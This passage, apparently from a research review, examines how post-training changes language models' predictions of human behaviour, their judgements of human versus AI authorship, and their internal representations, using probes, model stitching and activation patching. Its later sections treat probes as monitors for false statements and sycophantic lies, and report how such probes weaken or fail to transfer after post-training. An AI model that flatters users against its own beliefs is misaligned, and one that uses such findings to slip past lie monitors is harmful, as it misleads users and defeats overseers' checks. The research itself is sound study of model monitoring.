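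In the lotteries, people choose between two gambles and face no opponent. In a typical problem, one gamble pays $10 with a 60 per cent chance and $2 otherwise, for an average of $6.80, and the other pays $7 with an 80 per cent chance and $1 otherwise, for an average of $5.80. The post-trained Llama-3.1-8B predicted people's choices with a correlation of 0.67, against 0.19 for its base model. This improvement could come from better arithmetic or a better grasp of the task, without any shift towards predicting what people ought to do. It doesn't hold in every model family. Among the 21 Qwen pairs with at least 3 billion parameters, the base model had the higher correlation in 15, the post-trained model had the higher correlation in 3, and 3 were tied.

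### Whether the prompt format explains the gap

In the main comparison, the base models received plain text and the post-trained models received their chat template, so the difference in format could have confounded the result, as it does in many such studies. Shapira and colleagues checked this by giving both models in each pair the same format. The base models won by 5.0 to 1 with plain text and by 5.3 to 1 with the chat template, which they had not been trained on. The format may therefore account for part of the original 9.7 to 1, but most of the effect comes from the weights.

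Rewording the prompt did not help the post-trained models either. In bargaining and negotiation, the base models predicted people's choices better in 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked what a participant had decided, and in 100 of 106 when it described the player as selfish. So the gap was not just due to the post-trained models recommending a choice when the prompt had not explicitly asked for a prediction.

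The base models needed a structured prompt. Replacing the unfinished data field with "Answer:" reduced the share of their probability on the permitted words from about 90 per cent to below 10, which made a fair comparison impossible.

### Reading times

Reading times offer an earlier test of whether post-training makes a model's expectations less human. People generally spend longer on words they do not expect. The corresponding measure for a model is surprisal, its log loss on a word. In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) predicted reading times from word length and frequency, then measured how much adding surprisal from each of 26 models improved the prediction. They used one set of eye-tracking data and one in which readers revealed the text at their own pace.

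Their paper reports that instruction-tuned models often did worse than base models, but direct comparisons are mixed. GPT-3.5 models did worse than the GPT-3 base model. In the five matched pairs from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, surprisal from the tuned model fit better in eight of ten comparisons. Tuning mostly made LLaMA-2 worse on a different measure, the model's uncertainty before it processes the word.

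Tuned models show a consistent deficit in fitting human reading times only after adjusting for how well each model predicts text. Among base models, those that predict text less well tend to fit reading times better, probably because the strongest models predict words that no human reader would. Tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text, so on this trend it should have improved the fit considerably. In 32 of 34 cases, the tuned models fit worse than the trend among base models implied. Prompting for simple grammar or human-like predictions helped on some measures, but 448 of 468 results were still below the trend.

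Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, also found that tuning did not generally improve the fit to human reading times. In half of the tuned models, the fit stayed the same or got worse. Yet the tuned models' activations predicted readers' brain activity about 6 per cent better than those of the base models. Tuning can therefore make a model's activations better predictors of human brain activity without making its word predictions more human.

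Further training can also improve the fit between a model's surprisal and human reading times. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-2 models on garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. Afterwards, the smallest model's surprisal accounted for 73 to 83 per cent of the human slowdown on new garden-path sentences. The fit to ordinary reading improved too, although the models became worse at predicting text.

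These studies support the games result only loosely. A poorer fit to reading times indicates that a model has drifted away from human expectations, but not that it has drifted towards approved behaviour, because nobody approves or disapproves of how long a reader spends on a word.

### Simulating survey answers

Surveys give a partly contrary result. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 collections of human answers, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas, and scored how closely 45 models matched the distribution of answers. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than giving every answer equal probability. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after post-training, and other large models also tended to improve.

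Across 13 pairs, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The gain shrank steadily as opinions spread out, and the base models did better on the most divisive questions. Part of the overall gain may come from the measurement method. Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for the base models but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, because these were substantially more accurate than the post-trained models' token probabilities.

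*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two tasks. In emulation, a model answers as one survey participant, and the researchers pool 100 such answers. In estimation, the model states what percentage of people would choose each option. The researchers tested three pairs of models on 59 economic questions from a 2019 American survey, for the general public and six demographic groups. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, where lower is better and an even split across the options scores 0.271.

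| Model | Emulation, base → post-trained | Estimation, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 → 0.458 | 0.236 → 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 → 0.372 | 0.278 → 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 → 0.427 | 0.223 → 0.185 |

Post-training made emulation much worse in all three pairs and estimation slightly better in two. On this measure, the base models' emulation barely improved on an even split across the answer options. They did better on a measure that gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option, and they preserved more of the pattern of differences between groups. Base models shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70 per cent of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them, in effect answering as stereotypes. Some of the gap in emulation may come from the prompt format, since the base models were given an interview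 transcript and the post-trained models an instruction.

The post-trained Olmo 3 32B is the most informative case. Its pooled answers were off by 0.427, but its stated percentages were off by only 0.185. Like GPT-4o in the opinion-poll test described earlier, it had more information about the spread of opinion than its answers in the role of a participant showed. The same may be true of the models in the games. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training preserves the relevant knowledge and changes which behaviour the model expresses, but they measured only the probabilities of the decision words. Asking the post-trained models what percentage of people would refuse Alice's $4,800 after each opening offer would test that claim.

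## Human and AI authorship of a text

Laubrock looked inside the network for information missing from the model's single answers, which the survey studies did not do. The model had to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. This judgement is easy to mark because the researcher knows the right answer for every text. The model doesn't need to remember any facts, since the whole text is in its prompt.

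### The texts and the two-word answer

Laubrock used three collections of German texts, each of which matches human texts with AI texts on the same topics:

- 300 chat messages, cut to their first 25 words. Students wrote 61 of them for the study. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rest, in many cases after seeing a student's other messages as a guide to style.
- 103 segments of newspaper articles. A local journalist wrote 38, and GPT-5.4 wrote 65 from the same key facts.
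- 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Each of 119 chapters has one summary from the textbook and one from ChatGPT.

Six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged these texts, as did their final post-trained versions. The prompt states that either a human or an AI wrote the text, presents the text and asks which it was. Laubrock scores the answers in the same way as for true and false statements, but with "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human) as the two answer words:

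score = log P(KI) − log P(Mensch)

A model that gives "KI" a probability of 0.3 and "Mensch" 0.6 has a score of −0.69. A model that can tell AI texts from human ones should give the AI texts higher scores.

Probes separated human from AI text well. Laubrock trained them on activations at the end of the prompt, two thirds of the way up the network, and tested them on texts from other sources. The median d′ was 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. At these values, the probes ranked a pair of one human and one AI text correctly about 83, 97 and more than 99 per cent of the time, respectively.

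A simple classifier can separate human from AI text without any deep understanding of authorship. Using only word frequencies, it reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats, better than the typical probe, and an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the other two collections. The signs of AI writing also differ between kinds of text, and a feature that marks AI writing in a newspaper can mark human writing in a chat. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper segments and applied them to the chats, the probes for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 ranked the chats in the wrong order, with a median d′ of about −0.5.

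The models' own answers were far worse than the probes. The table gives their d′ on the same plain prompt, before and after post-training.

| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
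| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

Many of the base models also performed poorly as judges. Ten of their 18 results were below zero, and only Gemma 3 12B's result on the textbook summaries was close to those of the probes.

### Why bias cannot explain a negative d′

Suppose a model labels texts with positive scores as AI and texts with negative scores as human. Two AI texts score −3.0 and −2.5, and two human texts score −2.0 and −1.0, so the model calls all four human. Adding the same amount to every score can correct a bias toward one label, but it can't correct the order of the scores, and here both human texts score higher than both AI texts. Adding 2.2, for example, gives −0.8 and −0.3 for the AI texts and 0.2 and 1.2 for the human ones, so the model gets all four wrong.

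The models were also often biased towards one answer, giving the same one to more than 95 per cent of the texts in 23 of the 36 combinations of model and collection. A negative d′ therefore doesn't mean that most of the one-word answers were wrong.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most gaps between probes and a model's answers come from bias in the answers. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered yes every time. Yet the difference between its scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.96 for a probe. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. The base version already had a strong bias towards yes, so post-training did not create it.

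That account fits a model with a good ranking and a bad cut-off, but not one with a reversed ranking. Villuri and colleagues found reversed rankings when they replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's AUROC fell to 0.03. They attribute this to the model matching the letters to the wrong meanings, which is less likely with ordinary words such as "Mensch" and "KI".

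The models may instead have relied on the wrong features. Laubrock compared the models' answers on the chats with 34 measurable properties of the texts. Most post-trained models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI. In this collection, the human messages had more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Laubrock suggests the models may have an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and elaborate. The explanation doesn't fit every model, since Qwen3 relied on the wrong features before post-training and OLMo 2 mostly relied on the right ones after it.

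Larger and newer models may be better at telling AI text from human text. In a pilot study, none of four commercial models identified more than 16 per cent of the chat messages written by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as AI-written. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the messages fairly well (AUROC 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt), while GPT-5.4-mini's ranked them backwards (0.20 to 0.34). *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from three generations. The first generation tended to miss AI texts, the second tended to call human texts AI, and the latest made both errors about equally often.

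### The effect of post-training

On identical prompts, d′ was lower after post-training in 14 of Laubrock's 18 comparisons. The average change across the six model families was −0.34 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). The largest drop was from 1.64 to 0.68, for Gemma 3 12B on the textbook summaries. In that comparison, the base model ranked about 88 per cent of pairs correctly and the post-trained model about 68 per cent.

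The average is more reliable than any single comparison. Laubrock repeated the test with a paraphrased prompt and with the question before the text. The mean change across the three prompts was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with all three. For example, Qwen3's d′ on the newspaper segments fell by 0.65 with the original prompt but rose by 0.04 with the question first. The newspaper results also come from only 14 articles, so the reported intervals are probably too narrow.

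Most of the drops occurred during SFT. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT and ended at −0.44, while Apertus's fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and stayed there. One exception was OLMo 3 Instruct, whose d′ on the chats fell mainly during DPO. Preference training is therefore not the main cause, at least in the models with a released checkpoint for each stage.

With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries, so some of the failure comes from missing information about which features go with which label. Even with these examples, the post-trained model did worse than its base model in all five comparisons. On the chats, Gemma 3 4B had a d′ of 0.48 as a base model and −0.27 after post-training.

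In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found an apparently opposite effect. They showed a model one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. The chat version of Llama-3-8B gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human one in 52 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. The base model did so in 48 to 50 per cent, which is chance. When the texts had equal lengths, the chat model could hardly tell its own writing from other assistants', so it may have been recognising assistant prose in general.

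That would be close to Laubrock's task, except that each version of Llama judged its own output, whereas Laubrock gave both versions the same texts. A base model's output has less of a recognisable assistant style. Post-training might well teach a model to recognise its own way of writing while making it worse at spotting an AI that imitates a student.

### Using a stated base rate

Laubrock also tested whether the models use information about how common AI texts are. A sentence in the prompt stated that AI had written 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts in the study. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an AI wrote a text are the sum of the evidence in the text and the log-odds of the stated share. Raising the share from 20 to 80 per cent should therefore raise every score by

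log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models moved by 0.18 to 1.40, in the right direction but not far enough. Five of the six post-trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93, which was too far. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, moved by 1.21, about the same as its base model.

For a text with no evidence either way, an ideal judge would give AI authorship a probability of 20 per cent with the first prompt and 80 per cent with the second. If each model's shift is centred on 50 per cent, the Gemma 3 4B base model would go from about 48 to 52 per cent, and its post-trained version from about 0.5 to 99.5 per cent.

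Post-trained models overreact partly because they generally give more extreme scores. The stated share moved base models' scores by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and post-trained models' scores by 2.0 to 5.3, measured against the spread among texts of the same class. The wording also affected the size of the shift, which fell from 10.65 to 5.61 in post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the sentence named the human share first.

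Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found a similar weakness in base models. When a prompt stated how often a coin lands on heads, the base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent regardless of the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the coin always landed the same way. Both kinds of model came much closer to the right probability when the prompt listed actual flips. Base models may therefore learn more from examples than from a statement of the same information.

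### Stitching two checkpoints together

Probes and answers show that a readout has changed, but not which part of the network is responsible. To find out, Laubrock used model stitching, which builds a hybrid from two networks. According to *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Lenc and Vedaldi proposed a version of the method in 2015. For a model with 32 layers, the steps are:

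1. Take the first 8 layers from one checkpoint, such as the base model, and the other 24 from another, such as the SFT model.
2. Run a prompt through the 8 base layers and pass the resulting activations straight to the SFT layers.
3. Measure the hybrid's d′ and compare it with those of its two parents.
4. Repeat with the join at other layers, and with the SFT layers at the bottom.

Many stitching studies train a small connecting layer. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues warn in *Model Stitching* (2023) that such a layer may achieve good results without matching the representations the upper network normally receives. Laubrock's hybrids don't need one, because both checkpoints started from the same pretrained weights, and every hybrid still predicted ordinary text well.

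On the textbook summaries, the lower layers determined the result, which suggests that post-training changed more than how the last layers produce an answer. Apertus had a d′ of 0.59 with eight base layers under 24 SFT layers, compared with 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 for the SFT model. With eight SFT layers under 24 base layers, d′ was −0.50. In OLMo 2, replacing just the bottom six layers of the base model with SFT layers lowered d′ from −0.12 to −0.48, about the level of the SFT model.

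The hybrid with a d′ of 0.59 scored higher than both models it was made from, which raises the possibility of removing a side effect of post-training while keeping the benefits. But its confidence interval, 0.41 to 0.80, includes the base model's 0.43, and nobody has tested whether the hybrid still follows instructions. Another hybrid, with one SFT layer under 31 base layers, reached 0.73. Since a hybrid can score higher or lower than both of its source models, these scores don't measure precisely how much each layer contributes.

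Laubrock checked for this problem with true and false statements about diverse facts, a task that post-training had barely affected, and the hybrids stayed close to their parent models. The check is only partly reassuring because the models did well on that task, whereas their authorship judgements were near chance. Small disturbances can reorder the texts when judgements are that weak. On the chats, early base layers undid the effect of SFT, but the first eight SFT layers could not produce it. The experiments therefore show that early weights can carry much of the change, but not that it arises only there.

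Late layers mattered most for a different effect in Zhou (2026). *The Convergence Gap* found that instruction-tuned models settled on their final prediction later than base models. Zhou read off a prediction from every layer and measured its distance from the model's final prediction. Putting a tuned model's late feed-forward blocks (one of the two main parts of each layer) into its base model increased this distance by 0.34 on average, while early and middle blocks slightly reduced it.

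In a case study of Gemma, Zhou replaced the tuned model's late blocks with those of the base model. In an automatic comparison, the intact model's answers won on 94.7 per cent of prompts that tested assistant style. Replacing the early blocks barely changed the style score. The two studies are compatible if late layers mainly shape how an assistant writes and earlier ones affect how it interprets a question.

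### Exchanging activations at chosen positions

Stitching divides a network by layer. Activation patching can also divide it by position in the prompt. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced a version that works between a base model and its fine-tuned successors, and found that the base model's mechanism for keeping track of objects persisted in them. In Laubrock's experiments, it works as follows:

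1. Run the SFT model on a prompt and save its activations after layer 16 at every position.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, and stop after layer 16.
3. Overwrite the base model's activations at chosen positions, for example those of the text, with the saved ones.
4. Let the base model finish, record its score for "KI" against "Mensch", and repeat for all texts to obtain d′.

Each position can draw only on earlier positions, and the model produces its answer at the last one. Information about the text must therefore reach the last position either directly or through the question and answer cue that follow the text.

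At layer 16, swapping the base and SFT models' activations on the text had almost no effect. The Apertus base model's d′ stayed at 0.43 with the SFT model's activations on the text, but fell to −0.42 with the SFT model's activations after the text. Giving the SFT model the base model's activations after the text raised its d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

The text's own activations can still matter. By layer 16, the later positions have already taken in information from the text in the layers below. When Laubrock repeated the exchange at 12 layers, the text activations in the lower layers carried roughly a quarter to a half of the difference in most cases in Apertus, but none of it in OLMo 2. From layer 14 onwards, the positions after the text carried the difference in both models.

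Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, found a similar concentration after narrower fine-tuning, though their "base" models were already assistants. Loos and Eberle copied a fine-tuned model's cache, the stored information that later positions read from earlier ones, into the original model. This usually transferred habits such as always replying in German, but not skills such as extracting records from text. Much of the effect came from a few positions, including chat-template markers and the last token of the prompt. Laubrock's prompts had no template, so post-training can also act through an ordinary question.

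Refitted probes suggest that some models also lost information. At the position where the answer forms, these probes did worse after post-training in four of the six families on at least one collection. The largest loss was 0.90, in Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries. Probes still worked well on the activations of the text itself, so the model had not erased the distinction, but less of it was easy to recover where the answer forms.

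### Negated statements, where post-training helped

Nobody else can rerun the authorship experiments in full because the students have not consented to publication, the newspaper texts are confidential, and the textbook summaries are under copyright. Laubrock therefore repeated the main analyses on the public sets of true and false statements, including negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The repair already described in OLMo 2 and Apertus also appeared in the two Gemma models.

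| Model | d′ of answers, base | d′ of answers, final |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Probes reached the maximum of 4.54 in all six base models. The answers of the two Gemma base models are less certain because they rarely chose "True" or "False". There was nothing to repair in Qwen3 or OLMo 3, and OLMo 3 got slightly worse.

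The word "not" seems to have had no effect on how the base models represented statements. When Laubrock trained a probe on ordinary statements and applied it to negated ones, it tended to rank false statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. The probe was apparently detecting whether the city and country belong together. After SFT, d′ on the same test was 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus.

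Stitching located the repair mainly in layers 9 to 16. In OLMo 2, patching the SFT model's activations at the statement into the base model after layer 12 produced 82 per cent of the improvement. This worked almost as well when the statement came before the question, so SFT had changed how the model represents a negated statement, regardless of the question. But in Apertus, patching the statement's activations produced at most 23 per cent of the improvement, and most of the repair appeared at the positions after the statement. A change in the answers can therefore come from a better representation as well as a better readout.

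Post-training made little difference on statements about diverse facts. The base models' answers were already close to what probes could recover (in OLMo 2, for example, 1.79 for the answers and 2.15 for the probes), which left little unused information for post-training to bring out.

A test with genuine and fake hotel reviews was less conclusive. Probes reached a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0, but the models' answers scored between 0 and 0.86, and post-training raised some of these scores and lowered others. The base models shared the mistake of treating positive reviews as more likely to be genuine, although half of them were fake, and post-training removed this mistake in most models.

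### What 2,000 labelled examples can do

The training data may explain the different effects. Laubrock searched all 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. A large sample of the Apertus data gave a similar result. The search could have missed unusual phrasings, and a correlation in two datasets can't show which examples caused the change.

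To test the idea directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of these conversations, either alone or with 1,994 added judgements of German news texts. The added labels were correct in one condition and followed a stereotype in another, marking the more formal texts as AI regardless of who wrote them. The remaining conditions used random labels or an unrelated question about the text's topic. The table gives the average d′ of the answers over three training runs.

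| Test texts | Nothing added | Correct labels | Stereotype | Random labels | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, even though different AI models had written those texts. Training on an unrelated question did not have this effect. Probes had already found the information in the base model, and a small amount of training was enough to make the answers reflect it.

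The same correct labels pushed the answers on the chats below chance. The probes' d′ on the chats fell only from 1.42 to 1.32 after training, so the model had not lost the information. It had apparently learned to apply the signs of AI news writing to chats, where they indicate the wrong author. Laubrock tested this by fitting a probe for AI news in the base model and applying it to each chat. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on words or short strings of letters in the same news texts had weaker correlations, at 0.32 and 0.43, so the answers seem to have followed features that the base model already represented.

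The experiment shows that training data can set the direction of a readout, but it doesn't explain the drop in the released models. OLMo 2's official SFT lowered d′ to −0.50 on the textbook summaries, while training on the 20,000 conversations alone left it at −0.12, the same as in the base model. Those conversations were about 2 per cent of the official data, and Laubrock trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Either difference could explain why d′ didn't fall, and it isn't known which part of the official data made the answers worse.

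## Truth, sycophancy, harm and privacy in the activations

Developers want to use probes as monitors, for instance to detect when an assistant states something it represents as false. This is easier if a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint still works after post-training. For plain factual statements, the earlier probe seems to work about as well as one trained on the post-trained model.

### Truth directions

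Du and colleagues mapped where in the model facts affect the answer, and the maps hardly differed between the Llama-3.1-8B base model and its post-trained versions. The activations that mattered were at the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt. The maps might have agreed only because post-training never touched these facts, so the researchers repeated the test with facts from Tülu 3's SFT data. The Tülu SFT model had trained on those facts, but its map still had a correlation of 0.997 with the base model's.

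The truthfulness direction (the mean activation on true statements minus the mean on false ones) also carried over to the later model. Du and colleagues computed it from five sets of statements and tested it as a probe on a sixth. The table gives the percentage of statements each probe classified correctly. "Base probe" means the base model's probe, applied unchanged to the later model.

| Test statements | Base model, own probe | SFT, own probe | SFT, base probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base probe |
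|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical elements | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Various facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

On the Instruct model, the base model's probe averaged 93.2 per cent and the Instruct model's own probe averaged 92.7. For the city statements, the base model's probe did far better on the Instruct model's activations than on the base model's. The probe has a fixed cut-off at zero, so post-training may have moved the activations for true and false statements further apart, or only shifted them to the correct sides of the cut-off.

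Adding the direction to the activations also pushes a model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", and subtracting it does the reverse. Du and colleagues expressed the effect as a share of the largest possible change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For city statements in the Instruct model, the effect was 0.90 with the base model's direction and 0.88 with the Instruct model's own. In both the SFT and Instruct models, the effects of the base model's direction and the model's own differed by at most 0.04 on every set. This suggests that the models rely on much the same direction when they answer.

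These results come from a single prompt format. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on simple factual tasks, probes trained with and without an instruction to judge correctness found truth directions almost at right angles to each other, while differently worded instructions gave similar directions. A probe trained on bare statements in a base model could therefore fail on an assistant's conversations because the prompt is different, even if post-training had changed nothing.

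The refusal direction transferred much less reliably. Du and colleagues computed it in a similar way, from harmful and harmless requests, and found very low cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those of the later models. The Instruct model refused every harmless test request when they added its own refusal direction, but only 8 per cent when they added the base model's. The SFT model refused 85 per cent when they added the base model's direction. Without any added direction, the base model refused only about a fifth of harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" probably captures the harmfulness of a request more than a tendency to refuse.

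### Sycophantic answers

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a case where a probe for ordinary truth works less well after post-training. They asked a model multiple-choice science questions and took its answers as its beliefs, then asked again with a message from a user who claimed expertise and named an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie, and paired each lie with a case where the same user named the answer the model already believed. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can separate them only by detecting whether the model contradicts its own belief.

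For each model, researchers trained a new probe on true and false statements of four kinds (definitions, facts about the world, logic and fiction) and tested it on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the corresponding chat models. So the probes detected the lies only modestly well before post-training and barely at all afterwards.

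The chat models still contained the information, however. In the 70B chat model, a probe trained on the sycophantic answers themselves had an AUROC above 0.95. A single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe. The chat models differed from the base models in how much the direction for sycophantic lies overlapped with the direction for other falsehoods.

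This change could be small. Suppose, for simplicity, that activations vary equally in every direction and that the best probe for sycophantic lies has an AUROC of 0.95 (d′ 2.33). A probe at an angle θ to the best one keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. An AUROC of 0.74 (d′ 0.91) then corresponds to an angle of 67 degrees, and one of 0.62 (d′ 0.43) to 79 degrees. Turning the best direction 12 degrees further from the probe would therefore produce the whole drop in the 70B model without destroying any information.

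Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the ordinary angle between two probes can mislead. Ying and colleagues weight it by the covariance Σ of the test data:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes. This measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred between kinds of truth, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and two probes with nearly the same scores will have nearly the same AUROC, which makes the close fit less surprising.

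The drop after post-training is less certain outside the Llama family. In two pairs of Qwen2.5 models, it appeared only when Ying and colleagues fitted the probes with much stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Many directions can separate ordinary true statements from false ones almost perfectly, and the penalty affects which one the fitting produces. Some of the measured change may therefore come from how the probes were fitted.

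It is also unclear whether models use the direction shared by all these kinds of truth. In the 8B model, moving activations along directions specific to one kind of truth mostly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while moving them along the shared direction slightly reduced it. The shared direction may still be useful for detecting lies, even if the model doesn't use it to answer.

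### How much sycophancy comes before post-training

Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry could explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic than base models. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 models, from early pretraining to the released versions, and found that much of the sycophancy is already there before post-training.

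Each trial begins with a short moral account, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Capitulation is the probability of switching after disagreement minus the probability of switching after the neutral remark. The subtraction is needed because early checkpoints often switch even when the user hasn't disagreed. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B switched after 46 per cent of neutral remarks.

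Capitulation appeared at different points in different models. In OLMo 3 7B, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late stage of pretraining in which the developers add instruction data. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first available checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, capitulation stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Between the base model and the final release, capitulation rose in some models and fell in others, with a median change of 0.11.

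The OLMo result complicates any comparison with a base model, since a released base model may already have been trained on text that resembles assistant dialogue. It also weakens the geometric explanation of sycophancy, because if base models are already this sycophantic, a shift during post-training is unlikely to be the main reason that assistants are.

Post-training greatly affects which questions a model gives way on. Huang and Cai recorded the effect of disagreement on each of 240 accounts and tried to predict the released model's pattern from an earlier checkpoint. They first predicted it from only the checkpoint's behaviour without pressure, then added the checkpoint's responses to disagreement and measured how much the error fell. For six models that shared a base with others, adding responses from the model's own DPO checkpoint reduced the error by 85 to 98 per cent. Responses from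 a model trained from the same base by another route reduced it by at most 44 per cent, and those from the base model by at most 15 per cent.

A base model can therefore be about as sycophantic as its assistant and still predict poorly when the assistant will be sycophantic. This also limits how well sycophancy probes can transfer. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) transferred probes between six post-trained models from four families. For each pair, they ran 600 ordinary sentences through both models, found the rotation that best aligned one model's activations with the other's, and applied it to the probe. For properties of the prompt, such as whether a request is unsafe, the transferred probes kept 94 to 99.5 per cent of the above-chance AUROC. For sycophancy, the AUROC of a standard probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

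The sycophancy label there is whether the receiving model changes its answer to suit the user. The models agreed only weakly on which questions made them do this (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a probe that perfectly predicted one model's sycophancy would still make many mistakes on another. This disagreement explains only part of the drop. With a simpler probe based on mean activations, the drop was smaller, from 0.78 to 0.71, and Alpman and Altun attribute about two thirds of it to the direction transferring badly.

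### Harmful requests

Base models already represent whether a request is harmful. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944 in three base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in their aligned versions. Vocabulary explains part of this, since a classifier that only counted words reached about 0.84 on the same prompts.

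*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions to find out what post-training adds. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block. Each block adds a vector to the activations. The researchers trained probes on these vectors to detect harmful requests. They also measured how much each vector raised the probability of refusal words relative to compliance words, and whether this effect was larger for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

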